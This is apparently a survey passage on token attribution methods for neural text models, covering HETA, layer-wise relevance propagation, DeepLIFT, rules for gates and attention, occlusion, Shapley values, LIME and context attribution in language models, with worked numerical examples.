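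*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) moves the integration path from the input to the activations of one layer inside the network. A diffusion language model starts with masked tokens and fills them in over several steps. At each step, the method runs the model with and without the prompt and integrates along the straight line between the two sets of activations. The scores at that step add up to the prompt's effect on how strongly the model favours its own final answer. A negative score means that the token makes the model favour that answer less. The network produces the activations at both ends of the path, but may not produce those in between.

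*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) raises another difficulty: gradient noise can build up as a model generates one token after another. Its method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with the model's attention weights and needs no extra forward passes.

#### Second derivatives in HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add second derivatives. For a predicted token, the score of the i-th input token is

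R_i = M_i (βS_i + γI_i),

where β and γ are weights, both 0.5 by default. M_i is a gate that follows attention from the input token to the position of the prediction, taking into account the size of the vectors passed along. The gates add up to 1. I_i is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the distribution over next tokens changes when the input token is masked.

S_i, the second-order term, comes from the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the input changes. A sentence of 20 words with 300-dimensional embeddings has a Hessian with 36 million entries, so HETA does not compute it in full. It draws a random vector r with entries of 1 or −1 in the token's dimensions and 0 elsewhere, computes Hr, and adds up the absolute values of the entries of Hr in the token's dimensions. S_i is the average of this sum over several such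 vectors.

Second derivatives can detect an effect that the gradient misses. If we square Model A's output, the output and gradient for the text "film" are both 0, but shifting the word's vector in almost any direction raises the output. Gradient times input therefore gives "film" a score of 0, while S_i is positive.

Second derivatives do not solve the problem of flat regions, which Pramanik et al. use to motivate the method. Their example is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero although a large enough step would raise the output. The second derivatives are also zero there, as they are for "good good film" in Model B. For the smooth function log(1 + e^z), the first and second derivatives are both about 0.00005 at z = −10. The masking term I_i is more likely to detect such effects because it makes a large change to the input.

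They also show that integrated gradients gives zero scores for the path from (−1, −1) to (0, 0) in the same example. But the output is 0 at both ends, so there is no difference in output to divide between the inputs.

S_i is closer to sensitivity analysis than to a second-order contribution. The second-order Taylor term, ½δᵀHδ, depends on the change δ. S_i uses random vectors instead, so in the squared version of Model A its expected value is the same for "good", "film" and "dull". It also leaves out the parts of the Hessian that link different tokens, though capturing interactions was one of the aims. HETA's scores are never negative and need not sum to a specific total.

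In the paper's tests, the second-order term helped only in combination with the others. Replacing it with the squared gradient lowered agreement with labelled evidence from 0.89 to 0.81, but also cut the computing time for 1,000 examples from 455 to 240 seconds. On its own, the second-order term reached 0.68, compared with 0.82 for the masking term. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper also reports values of up to 5.1 on another measure that by definition cannot exceed 1.

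## Propagating relevance backwards through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the value of the output instead of measuring its slope. It splits the target score among the units of the layer below, then splits each unit's share, called its "relevance", among the units below it, and continues until every entry of the embedding table has its own relevance. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced the method for image classifiers in 2015, and Arras and colleagues first applied it to text in their 2016 newsgroup study. Montavon and colleagues compare it to an electrical circuit, in which as much current leaves each junction as enters it.

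### From the output to the words

Most units in a network compute a weighted sum, z_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j, and then apply an activation function. If unit j has relevance R_j, the usual rule for text gives its i-th input the share

R_{i←j} = R_j · x_i w_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)),

where ε is a small positive number. Apart from ε, an input's share is proportional to the amount it added to the sum. The whole procedure, with this "ε-rule" as its second step, is:

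1. Run the network forward and store every value. Set the relevance of the target output to f and that of all other outputs to 0.
2. At each weighted sum, split the relevance with the formula above. An input that feeds several units adds up its shares from all of them.
3. At an activation function, which has one input and one output, pass the relevance on unchanged.
4. At a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest of several values, give all the relevance to the largest.
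5. Add up the D scores in each word's row.

Propagating relevance backwards takes one forward and one backward pass, as computing the gradient does. In Model A, if we ignore ε, each entry's share is the entry times its weight. The words in "good film dull" therefore score 3.5, 0 and −3, the same as with gradient times input. The two methods also agree on many larger networks.

The number ε keeps the shares smaller when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a hidden unit has a relevance of 1 and two inputs that contribute 3 and −2.99. Their sum is 0.01, so without ε their shares would be 300 and −299. With ε = 0.01, the value in the newsgroup study, the shares are 150 and −149.5. These add up to only 0.5, so half the relevance is lost.

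In the newsgroup network, each filter passes all its relevance to the pair of words that produced its highest response, and the ε-rule then splits it over the pair's 600 embedding entries. A small change in the text can move all the relevance to another pair. Montavon and colleagues prefer to split the filter's relevance among the pairs in proportion to their responses, so responses of 2.0 and 1.9 would get 51% and 49%. The scores then change smoothly, but the second pair gets almost half the relevance for a response that the network discarded.

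### Where relevance leaks

If no relevance is lost, the relevance in every layer adds up to f. This property is called conservation and is the counterpart of completeness. Apart from ε, relevance is lost mainly to the bias b_j, which adds to z_j but belongs to no input. Suppose Model A also adds a constant 1 to its output, so that "good film dull" gets 1.5. The words still score 3.5, 0 and −3, which total 0.5, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1.

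In the newsgroup study, Arras and her co-authors avoided this by sharing the bias and ε equally among a unit's inputs, which makes conservation exact. Each of the six table entries in the example would get an extra 1/6, and the words would score 3.83, 0.33 and −2.67. The total is now right, but "film" has a positive score for evidence it did not supply. In their 2017 work on film reviews, Arras and colleagues made this sharing optional and let the biases absorb relevance by default. The default seems better for finding out what a particular word did.

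A later comparison, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025), points out that the word scores add up exactly to the output only if all biases are zero. Setting the biases to zero is therefore a useful way to check whether a program implements LRP correctly.

LRP can also handle saturation. In Model B, which caps the sum at 1, the output for "good good film" is 1. If we treat the cap as a single activation function, the output's relevance of 1 passes unchanged to the sum, which is 7. Each "good" contributed 3.5 of the 7, so the words score 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the same as with integrated gradients from a zero baseline. The gradient is zero at this input, but LRP doesn't use the slope of the cap.

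However, the result depends on how we write the cap. We can also write the same function as 1 − h, where h = max(0, 1 − s) and s is the sum. For "good good film", h is 0, so the constant 1 absorbs all the relevance and every word scores 0. LRP therefore violates the axiom of implementation invariance.

### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, proposed a related method, DeepLIFT, that divides up a difference in output. It runs the network on the input and on a baseline and records how much each unit's value differs between the two runs. At a weighted sum, an input that differs by Δx_i contributes w_i Δx_i. At an activation function, the "Rescale rule" uses the multiplier

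m = Δy / Δx,

the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. DeepLIFT combines the multipliers from layer to layer just as backpropagation combines derivatives. The contributions add up to the difference between the two outputs.

With zero vectors as the baseline for "good good film" in Model B, the sum changes by 7 and the output by 1. The multiplier is 1/7, so the words again score 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the baseline is instead the padding vector from the earlier example, whose w·e is −1.5, the baseline sum and output are both −4.5. The sum rises by 11.5 and the output by 5.5, so the multiplier is about 0.48. Each "good" scores 2.39 and "film" scores 0.72, and the three scores add up to 5.5.

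DeepLIFT assigns no relevance to biases because they are the same for the input and the baseline, so they cancel. Shrikumar and her co-authors illustrate this with a unit that computes max(0, x − 10). At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1, but gradient times input gives x a score of 10.1 and the bias a score of −10. With a baseline of 0, the Rescale rule gives x a score of 0.1.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) writes DeepLIFT's Rescale rule in the form of LRP, with each contribution replaced by its difference from the baseline, and shows that within one layer the rule is equivalent to integrated gradients. Integrated gradients uses the average slope of the function between the baseline and the input, which equals the change in output divided by the change in input, and this ratio is DeepLIFT's multiplier. Over several layers the methods can differ,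 because DeepLIFT assumes a straight line in every layer, while integrated gradients follows a straight line only in the input and the hidden units may follow curves.

For the minimum of two positive numbers, the Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller one, as integrated gradients does. Shrikumar and her colleagues considered this misleading and added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative changes separately. This is meant to bring the results closer to Shapley values, which average each input's effect over every order in which the inputs can be added.

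### Multiplication and gates

None of these rules covers the multiplication of two values that both depend on the text, which is common in text networks. An LSTM processes a text word by word and multiplies many of its internal signals by "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of a signal passes. If z_j = z_g · z_s, where z_g is the gate and z_s the signal, LRP needs a rule for dividing R_j between them. Arras and colleagues describe four such rules in their 2019 comparison. The table applies them to a gate of 0.5, a signal of −0.4 and a relevance of 1.

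| Rule | Gate's share of R_j | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Proportional | z_g / (z_g + z_s) | 5 | −4 |
| Absolute | abs(z_g) / (abs(z_g) + abs(z_s)) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Half and half | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Arras and her co-authors proposed the first rule in 2017. They argued that it accounts for the gate indirectly, because a nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the product contributes little to later sums and gets little relevance from them. On this view, the gate doesn't need a further share of the relevance.

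The proportional rule treats the gate and the signal as if the network added them instead of multiplying them. The two can then nearly cancel, as in the table, where one unit of relevance is split into 5 and −4. Using absolute values prevents this, but the shares still don't reflect the multiplication. A gate of 0.9 would get 90% of the relevance and a signal of 0.1 only 10%, although doubling either would double the product.

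The half-and-half rule divides a product's relevance equally between its two factors. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives the rule from Shapley values with a baseline of zero. If we switch on the factors one at a time, the first leaves the product at 0 and the second raises it to its full value. Averaging over both orders gives each factor half, and with N factors each gets 1/N.

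This derivation depends on zero being the right baseline for a gate. A gate usually applies the sigmoid function to a weighted sum, so its value is 0.5 when the sum is 0. If we take 0.5 as the gate's baseline and 0 as the signal's, a gate that stays at 0.5 gets no relevance and the signal gets all of it. With a gate of 0.9 and a signal of 1, the same averaging gives the gate 0.2 and the signal 0.7. The choice between the first and fourth rules therefore depends partly on which gate value counts as neutral.

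When the signal receives all the relevance, a word gets no credit for opening or closing a gate. Negations still had sensible scores in the examples that Arras and her co-authors published in 2017, although this rule might be expected to hide words such as "not". For the class "very negative", "n't" scored negatively before "waste" and positively before "worth", so at least part of the effect of negation must have passed through the signals. Arras and her co-authors later compared all four rules on an arithmetic task with known answers.

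Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues proposed for LSTMs in 2018, works forwards instead. According to the 2019 comparison, it splits the network's internal state at every step into two vectors, β for the part due to a chosen word or phrase and γ for everything else, by replacing the activation functions with linear approximations. The final state is β_T + γ_T, and the phrase's score for class c is w_c · β_T, where w_c contains the output weights for that class. The method scores a phrase such as "not good" directly, without adding up the scores of its words, but it needs a new pass through the text for every word or phrase. It also has its own version of the gate problem, because multiplying two such sums produces terms that mix β and γ, and a rule has to assign them to one or the other.

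### Attention and layer normalisation

In a transformer, attention multiplies weights by values. At each position, an attention head computes a weighted average of "value" vectors from the tokens it can read. To get the weights, it takes the dot product of a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" vector from each token, then applies a softmax to the results. A token can therefore affect the output through both its value and its effect on the weights.

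Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that gradient times input does not conserve relevance in attention heads. Suppose the query is 1 and the head reads two tokens, one with key and value 1 and the other with key and value −1. The weights are 0.881 and 0.119, so the output is 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.762. Gradient times input gives the two tokens 1.091 and 0.091 and the query 0.420, for a total of 1.602. This exceeds the output by 0.840 because the keys and the query also affect the weights. In Ali and colleagues' general analysis, the excess depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the values.

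Layer normalisation causes the opposite problem. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by the square root of their variance plus a tiny constant c. Ali and her co-authors proved that the fraction of relevance that gets through is

1 − Var / (c + Var).

With a variance of 1 and c = 10⁻⁶, only about a millionth of the relevance is left, because scaling the input vector barely changes the normalised one.

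Their solution is to hold the attention weights and the normalising factor constant at their forward values during the backward pass. Attention and normalisation then become ordinary weighted sums, to which the usual LRP rule applies. Instead of writing new propagation rules, programmers can mark the weights and the factor as constants with the "detach" command and compute gradient times input as usual.

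In the example, the two tokens now score 0.881 and −0.119, and the total matches the output, but the query scores 0. As Arras and her co-authors note in their 2025 comparison, holding the attention weights constant applies the signal-takes-all rule again, with those weights as the gates. A token that only directs attention therefore receives no relevance.

Achtibat and her co-authors wanted to give the queries and keys a share as well. AttnLRP keeps the constant factor in layer normalisation but changes the treatment of attention:

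1. It divides the relevance of each product of weight and value in half.
2. It passes the weights' half back through the softmax. If z_i are the attention scores, a_i the weights and R_i their relevance, score i gets z_i (R_i − a_i Σ_j R_j).
3. It divides the result in half between the query and the keys.

The softmax step does not conserve relevance. A softmax over N tokens returns weights of 1/N even when all the scores are 0, and Achtibat et al. regard this default output as a hidden bias that should absorb some of the relevance.

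| Method | First token | Second token | Query | Total (output 0.762) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.091 | 0.091 | 0.420 | 1.602 |
| Constant attention (Ali and colleagues) | 0.881 | −0.119 | 0 | 0.762 |
| AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues) | 0.493 | −0.007 | 0.105 | 0.591 |

The second token lowers the output through its value, but its low attention score leaves more weight for the first token. In AttnLRP, these effects almost cancel.

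Earlier attempts to enforce strict conservation made the relevance scores unstable, so a rule that loses some relevance can be more useful than one that conserves all of it. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) approximates the softmax with a Taylor expansion and shares the constant term equally among the inputs. An input that equals zero can then receive relevance, and the next step divides by that zero. When Achtibat et al. tried this on a question about Mount Everest, the token scores reached magnitudes of about 10¹⁵, while those from AttnLRP and the constant-attention method stayed between −4 and 4.

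Both approaches remain in use. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), DAVE, a recent method for image transformers, also holds the attention weights and normalisation statistics constant. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the AttnLRP rules unchanged. Arras and her co-authors made AttnLRP easier to compute. To divide the relevance of a product ab in half, they replace the product with ½ab plus a constant copy of ½ab, which leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient. Their program took roughly half to two thirds as long as the original AttnLRP software.

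*Revisiting LRP* points out that existing versions of LRP for transformers also violate conservation at the input, because they ignore positional encoding, such as BERT's position vectors.

### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, send a vector backwards instead of relevance values. A language model computes the score of a possible next token as the dot product of its final internal vector and that token's "unembedding" vector. Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) finds the vector that plays the same role at the input:

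1. Run the model forward once and store its internal values.
2. Start with the unembedding vector of the target token.
3. At each layer, keep this vector, because transformer layers add their output to what they receive. Then add the vectors obtained by sending it backwards through the feed-forward block and the attention heads, with their internal values held fixed.
4. At the input, take the dot product of each token's embedding with the vector that has arrived at its position.

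In Model A, the vector at the input would be w, and a word's score would be w·e. The same backward pass also scores attention heads and individual units inside the model.

LTP sends the vector along several paths and gives each a weight. In attention, the default is 0.5 for the value path and 0.25 each for the query and key paths. The feed-forward block multiplies two signals, and each gets 0.5. For the softmax, Jantsch and his co-authors use the approximation from AttnLRP. With the default weights, the attention step therefore divides the output as AttnLRP does, and the two-token example gives the same scores. LTP mainly adds the ability to change these weights.

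LTP also inherits the loss of relevance at the softmax. On 200 factual sentences, it lost about 2.3% of the total relevance per layer. At the input layer, the average gap between the sum of the scores and the target score was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input, on a normalised scale where 0 means perfect conservation. LTP is designed as a decomposition method, but its token scores are not exact shares of the output.

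### Who chooses the rules?

The main objection to all these methods is that people choose the rules by hand, and different rules give different answers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example, in which a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24 and relevance is divided in half at each multiplication. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the numbers get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Dividing relevance equally among all three at once would give 8 each, as integrated gradients does from a zero baseline. The problem can arise in real models, because attention without a softmax multiplies three matrices and can do so in either order. In small image classifiers of this kind, trained for the paper, the order changed the relevance scores.

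They also found that holding attention constant on BERT matched the effect of removing a token more closely than AttnLRP did, especially in the middle and later layers. Achtibat and colleagues had reported the opposite ranking on other models with a different test. In their 2025 comparison, Arras and colleagues found that the better rule depended on the model family, but they could not explain why.

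Even for a single weighted sum, there are several rules for dividing relevance among the inputs. The αβ-rule divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times the relevance among the negative ones, where α − β = 1. Another rule, for first layers whose inputs can be any real number, divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. The table applies these rules to "good film dull" in Model A.

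| Rule | good | film | dull |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule, with ε close to 0 | 3.5 | 0 | −3 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1 and β = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2 and β = 1 | 0.90 | 0.04 | −0.44 |
| Squared weights | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Every row adds up to the output of 0.5, apart from rounding, so we can't use conservation to choose between them. The squared-weight rule gives every word the same score, as squared-gradient sensitivity does. The ε-rule is clearly the best for this model, because its scores are the terms that the model adds up. A deep network has no such list of terms to check the scores against.

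Deep Taylor decomposition is an attempt to derive the rules from a common principle. Montavon and colleagues explain it for ReLU units, which compute max(0, z). They assume that a unit's relevance is its value times a positive factor that stays roughly constant when the inputs change. They look for a nearby "root point", a set of inputs for which the relevance is zero, and take a first-order Taylor expansion around it. Each input's share of the relevance is the derivative with respect to that input times the difference between the input and its value at the root point.

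Suppose a unit computes max(0, a₁ − a₂), with a₁ = 2, a₂ = 1 and a relevance of 1. The procedure keeps a₂, whose weight is negative, at 1 and lowers a₁ until the unit's output reaches zero, at a₁ = 1. Only a₁ has changed, so it receives all the relevance. In general, this search gives the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0. Applying the rule in each layer produces relevance scores for the input.

This answers part of the objection, because a rule now follows from stated assumptions that others can examine. But the assumptions are restrictive, since the derivation requires zero or negative biases and the factor is only approximately constant. There is also more than one possible root point. If we shrink both inputs of the same unit towards zero instead, the expansion gives them 2 and −1, which are the shares under the ε-rule. Searching for a root point in other directions produces the rules for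 other kinds of input, including the squared-weight rule.

The same freedom exists in transformers. Achtibat et al. expand the softmax around the actual input and let the constant term absorb relevance. For layer normalisation, they expand around zero and leave the constant term out, because an expansion around the actual input would absorb almost everything. Both choices are reasonable, but neither follows from the theory. Deep Taylor decomposition replaces the choice of a rule with the choice of an expansion point and a treatment of the constant term.

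In practice, people often choose a rule by its test results. If the standard rules give unsatisfactory results, Montavon and his co-authors advise trying others and choosing the one that does best when the highest-scoring features are removed. Good results on the same kind of test are then weak evidence that the chosen rule is correct in general. The best choice can also depend heavily on the purpose. In Jantsch and colleagues' experiments with LTP, token scores were best when the value path and its feed-forward counterpart had 50% to 70% of the weight, while scores for internal components were best at about 20%. The researchers chose 50% as a compromise.

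## Removing or replacing words

Occlusion scores a word by removing it, running the network again and recording how much the output falls. It needs no gradients and no rules for dividing relevance inside the network, so it also works when only the model's outputs are available. The researcher still has to decide what to put in the word's place. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) traces the technique to a 2008 paper by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and to Zeiler and Fergus's experiments with partly covered images.

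### Ways to remove a word

The simplest choice is to replace the word's vector with zeros. Arras and colleagues give two versions of the score, one for the class score and one for the probability:

R_t = f(x) − f(x with x_t = 0)

R_t = P_c(x) − P_c(x with x_t = 0).

Another option is to delete the word and close the gap. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016) does this and measures how much the network's representation of the whole sentence changes. One can also replace the word with a mask, an "unknown word" token or another real word.

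Deleting a word and replacing it with zeros can give different scores, even in a simple model. Suppose Model A averages its terms instead of adding them, so "good film dull" has an output of 0.5/3, or 0.17. Replacing "film" with zeros leaves this unchanged, so "film" scores 0. Deleting "film" raises the output to 0.5/2, or 0.25, because the text is shorter, so "film" scores −0.08.

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) scores a word as (S′ − S)/S, where S is the negative log-probability of the correct label and S′ is its value without the word. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the reported scores fit this version.) Dividing by S makes the scores depend heavily on the network's initial confidence in the correct label. A word whose removal lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.5 scores about 68, while one whose removal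 lowers it by the same amount, from 0.6 to 0.11, scores about 3.3.

The scores were for the correct label, even when the network had predicted another, so negative scores pointed to words that misled the network. The most negative score, −0.90, was for "revelatory" in an unfavourable review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance".

Scoring T words takes T forward passes, plus one for the original text. A 400-word newsgroup post needs 401 passes, while the squared gradient needs two. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all the scores of a prompt together. For an error proportional to ε, the number of model evaluations grows as √(log(1/ε))/ε, regardless of the prompt's length. This guarantee requires the model's Taylor coefficients to satisfy a stability condition, and it holds with constant probability. The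 researchers found coefficients consistent with that condition in a small language model.

### Between sensitivity and attribution

Occlusion is a sensitivity test that changes one factor at a time, as many classical designs do, but its step goes all the way to the baseline. It is also an attribution relative to that baseline. Ancona and colleagues show the connection by writing the score of an input x_i as the input times an average gradient:

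f(x) − f(x with x_i = 0) = x_i ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x with x_i replaced by αx_i) dα.

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to one variable. Gradient times input uses only the gradient at α = 1. Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together, while occlusion moves one and leaves the others at their full values.

For a word, x_i becomes the vector x_t and the product becomes a dot product. Occluding the D entries separately and adding up their scores is a different calculation from removing the whole word. In "good film", Model B has a sum of 3.5 and an output of 1. Setting only the first entry of "good" to zero lowers the sum to 0.5, so that entry scores 0.5. Setting only the second entry to zero lowers the sum to 3, which is still above the cap of 1, so that entry scores 0. The two scores add up to 0.5, but removing the whole word lowers the output by 1.

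### Redundant words

Like sequential integrated gradients, occlusion gives each "good" in "good good film" a score of 0 in Model B, because removing only one leaves the output at 1. However, these are the only two words that raised the output, and removing both lowers it to 0.

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates the same error with the expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value does not change the answer, so a method that hides one value at a time scores both as irrelevant. The opposite error occurs when a network outputs 1 only if two words are present together. Removing either word lowers the output by 1, so their scores add up to 2.

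Redundancy can also reduce scores without making them zero. *TempShap* (2026), a study of time-series forecasting, tested two equally noisy copies of one signal. Removing one copy at a time gave the pair about half the credit that removing both together would give.

Li and colleagues found redundancy inside word embeddings. In the widely used GloVe embeddings, with 50 dimensions, erasing the 31st dimension reduced performance the most on almost every task. When they removed that dimension and retrained the networks, the 26th became dominant. Networks retrained without either dimension performed as well as before. A high occlusion score shows that a trained network relies on a feature, but another network might get the same information from other features.

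### Shapley values

Shapley values address redundancy by measuring a word's effect in many partial texts. Let N be the set of n words in the text, and let v(S) be the output when only the words in S are present. The score of word i is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The weight is the share of all orders of the words in which exactly the words in S come before i. For the first "good" in "good good film", the calculation has four terms:

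| Words already present | Weight | Effect of adding the first "good" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1 |
| "film" | 1/6 | 1 |
| The second "good" | 1/6 | 0 |
| The second "good" and "film" | 1/3 | 0 |

The weighted sum is 0.5. The second "good" also scores 0.5, and "film" scores 0 because adding it never changes the output.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko cite a 1953 theorem by Lloyd Shapley showing that only these scores satisfy four axioms. The axioms correspond to completeness, symmetry preservation, Sensitivity(b) and linearity, which integrated gradients also satisfies. But the scores depend on how one defines the output for a partial text. In "1 OR 1", Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat a hidden value as equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected result with both values hidden is 3/4. The actual result is 1, which leaves only 1/4 to divide between the two values, and each scores 1/8.

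Shapley values also differ from integrated gradients on other texts. For "good good film dull" in Model B, with zero vectors as the baseline, the scores are:

| Method | Each "good" | film | dull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.875 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Shapley values | 1.08 | 0 | −1.17 |

Every set of scores adds up to the output, which is 1, although for occlusion this is a coincidence. The Shapley value of "dull" is negative because the word lowers the output of partial texts with fewer than two copies of "good".

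A Shapley value does not show whether a word is redundant. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this with two identical models, which correspond to the two copies of "good". Each model gets a Shapley value of 0.5, although the other could replace it. Two words that independently add 0.5 to an output would also get 0.5 each. Comparing Shapley values with occlusion scores would tell these cases apart, because under occlusion the independent words would each score 0.5 and the redundant words would each score 0.

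### Sampling and LIME

Computing exact Shapley values for a 20-word sentence requires running the model on more than a million subsets of the words. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead sample random orders of the features and, for each feature, average the change in output from adding it to the features before it. With 100 random orders, a 20-word sentence takes about 1,900 runs of the model.

LIME also runs the network on partial texts, but it fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

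1. Represent the text as a list of 1s, one for each distinct word.
2. Create many copies with random words removed, changing their entries to 0, and run the classifier on each copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original text.
4. Fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs, using at most K words. Each word's coefficient is its score.

LIME uses one feature per distinct word, so removing "good" from "good good film" removes both copies. LIME can therefore detect their joint effect, but synonyms such as "good" and "great" are still separate features.

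Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the explanation highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a different choice of weights makes this kind of linear fit return Shapley values. For M features, a copy that keeps k of them gets the weight

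(M − 1) / [(M choose k) · k · (M − k)].

The weight is infinite for the full and empty texts, so the fit must match both exactly. With three words, all other copies have equal weight, and the fit for "good good film" in Model B gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. LIME's weights decrease as more words are removed, while these weights are the same whether a copy keeps k words or loses k words. Lundberg and Lee call their version Kernel SHAP.

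### Texts unlike the training data

All these methods run the network on incomplete texts, which may be very unlike its training data. In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) imagine a classifier that rates ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly rates "It's a masterpiece." as positive, but deleting almost any word could change the prediction. Occlusion would then give high scores to words that carry no sentiment.

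Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, found a milder case in "It's also, clearly, great fun." Replacing the second comma with padding lowered the probability of a positive review from 0.979 to 0.890.

One could defend the score because the network did respond to the missing comma. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that replacing the features caused the change, but object that the response may depend on the random starting weights or the designer's settings, while people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data. For example, if a classifier trains only on single words, masking a word always produces the input "mask", which the training data never taught it to classify.

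Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words in BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the loss of accuracy, assuming that unfamiliar inputs cause larger losses. Using mask tokens and blocking attention to the removed tokens caused the smallest losses. On film reviews with BERT, zero vectors reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than mask tokens did.

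They also trained classifiers on incomplete texts, adding a copy of each example with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of 0.7 points but raised it on incomplete ones by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice of removal method made almost no difference. This is a good solution for someone still training a classifier, but explaining an existing one this way requires changing it.

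### Replacing words with plausible ones

Harbecke and Alt leave the classifier unchanged and fill the gap with words that a language model considers likely. Their method, OLM, replaces the output for the incomplete text with an average:

R_i = f(x) − Σ_v p(v | rest of the text) · f(x with word i replaced by v).

In a test on the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", BERT's replacements for "forced" included "warm" and "beautiful", and both made the classifier switch to positive. OLM gave "forced" a high score, while deleting the word or replacing it with the unknown-word token did not.

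They also calculated the standard deviation of the outputs across the replacements. This measures the classifier's sensitivity to the position and has the same value whichever word is actually there. Its average correlation with absolute gradients was only 0.29 to 0.37 on three tasks. OLM's own correlation with deletion ranged from 0.25 to 0.60. These figures show that the methods measure different things, but not which is better.

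Kim and colleagues use the same kind of average but report the change in log-odds. They speed up the calculation by considering only replacement words to which BERT gives a probability above 0.00001. Across 500 explanations, words that people had labelled neutral scored 0.053 on average, compared with 0.175 when the replacement was a zero vector.

The method gives predictable words low scores even when the classifier uses them. Suppose a language model gives "good" a 90% probability and "dull" 10% in the first position of "good film". In Model A, the average output over these replacements is 0.9 × 3.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.85, so "good" scores 0.65 instead of 3.5. If the language model gave "good" 100%, the score would be 0. Many neutral words, such as "to", are easy to predict, so lower scores for them do not necessarily mean that the method describes the classifier better.

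In the comparison by Hase and colleagues, plausible replacements were often more than 10 points worse than the best method. But accuracy may be an unfair test of them, because a fluent replacement can change the correct label, as when "failure" replaces "masterpiece".

### Prompts to language models

For a language model, the output to explain is often the log-probability of its response. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes AttriBoT, which scores each part of the context by approximating how much this log-probability falls when that part is removed. The paper uses each part's share of the positive scores to judge whether an answer came from the context or from the model's existing knowledge. But if two passages state the same fact, removing only one may have no effect, and the method could wrongly attribute the answer to existing knowledge.

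Removal can also give part of the input too much credit. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the question from a prompt disrupts the response so much that the question can get nearly all the credit, even when the evidence is in the retrieved text. Repeated passages can also get extra credit. This would happen in Model A, where every additional "good" scores another 3.5, but the opposite happens in Model B.

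*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token to avoid unfamiliar inputs, which suits only models trained with masks. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) instead average over replacement tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities. The model predicts each token only from those before it, so they use Bayes' rule to account for the later tokens in the prompt too. Each replacement's weight is proportional to its probability given the earlier tokens, times the probability of the later tokens with that replacement in place. The exact calculation covers the entire vocabulary at every position.

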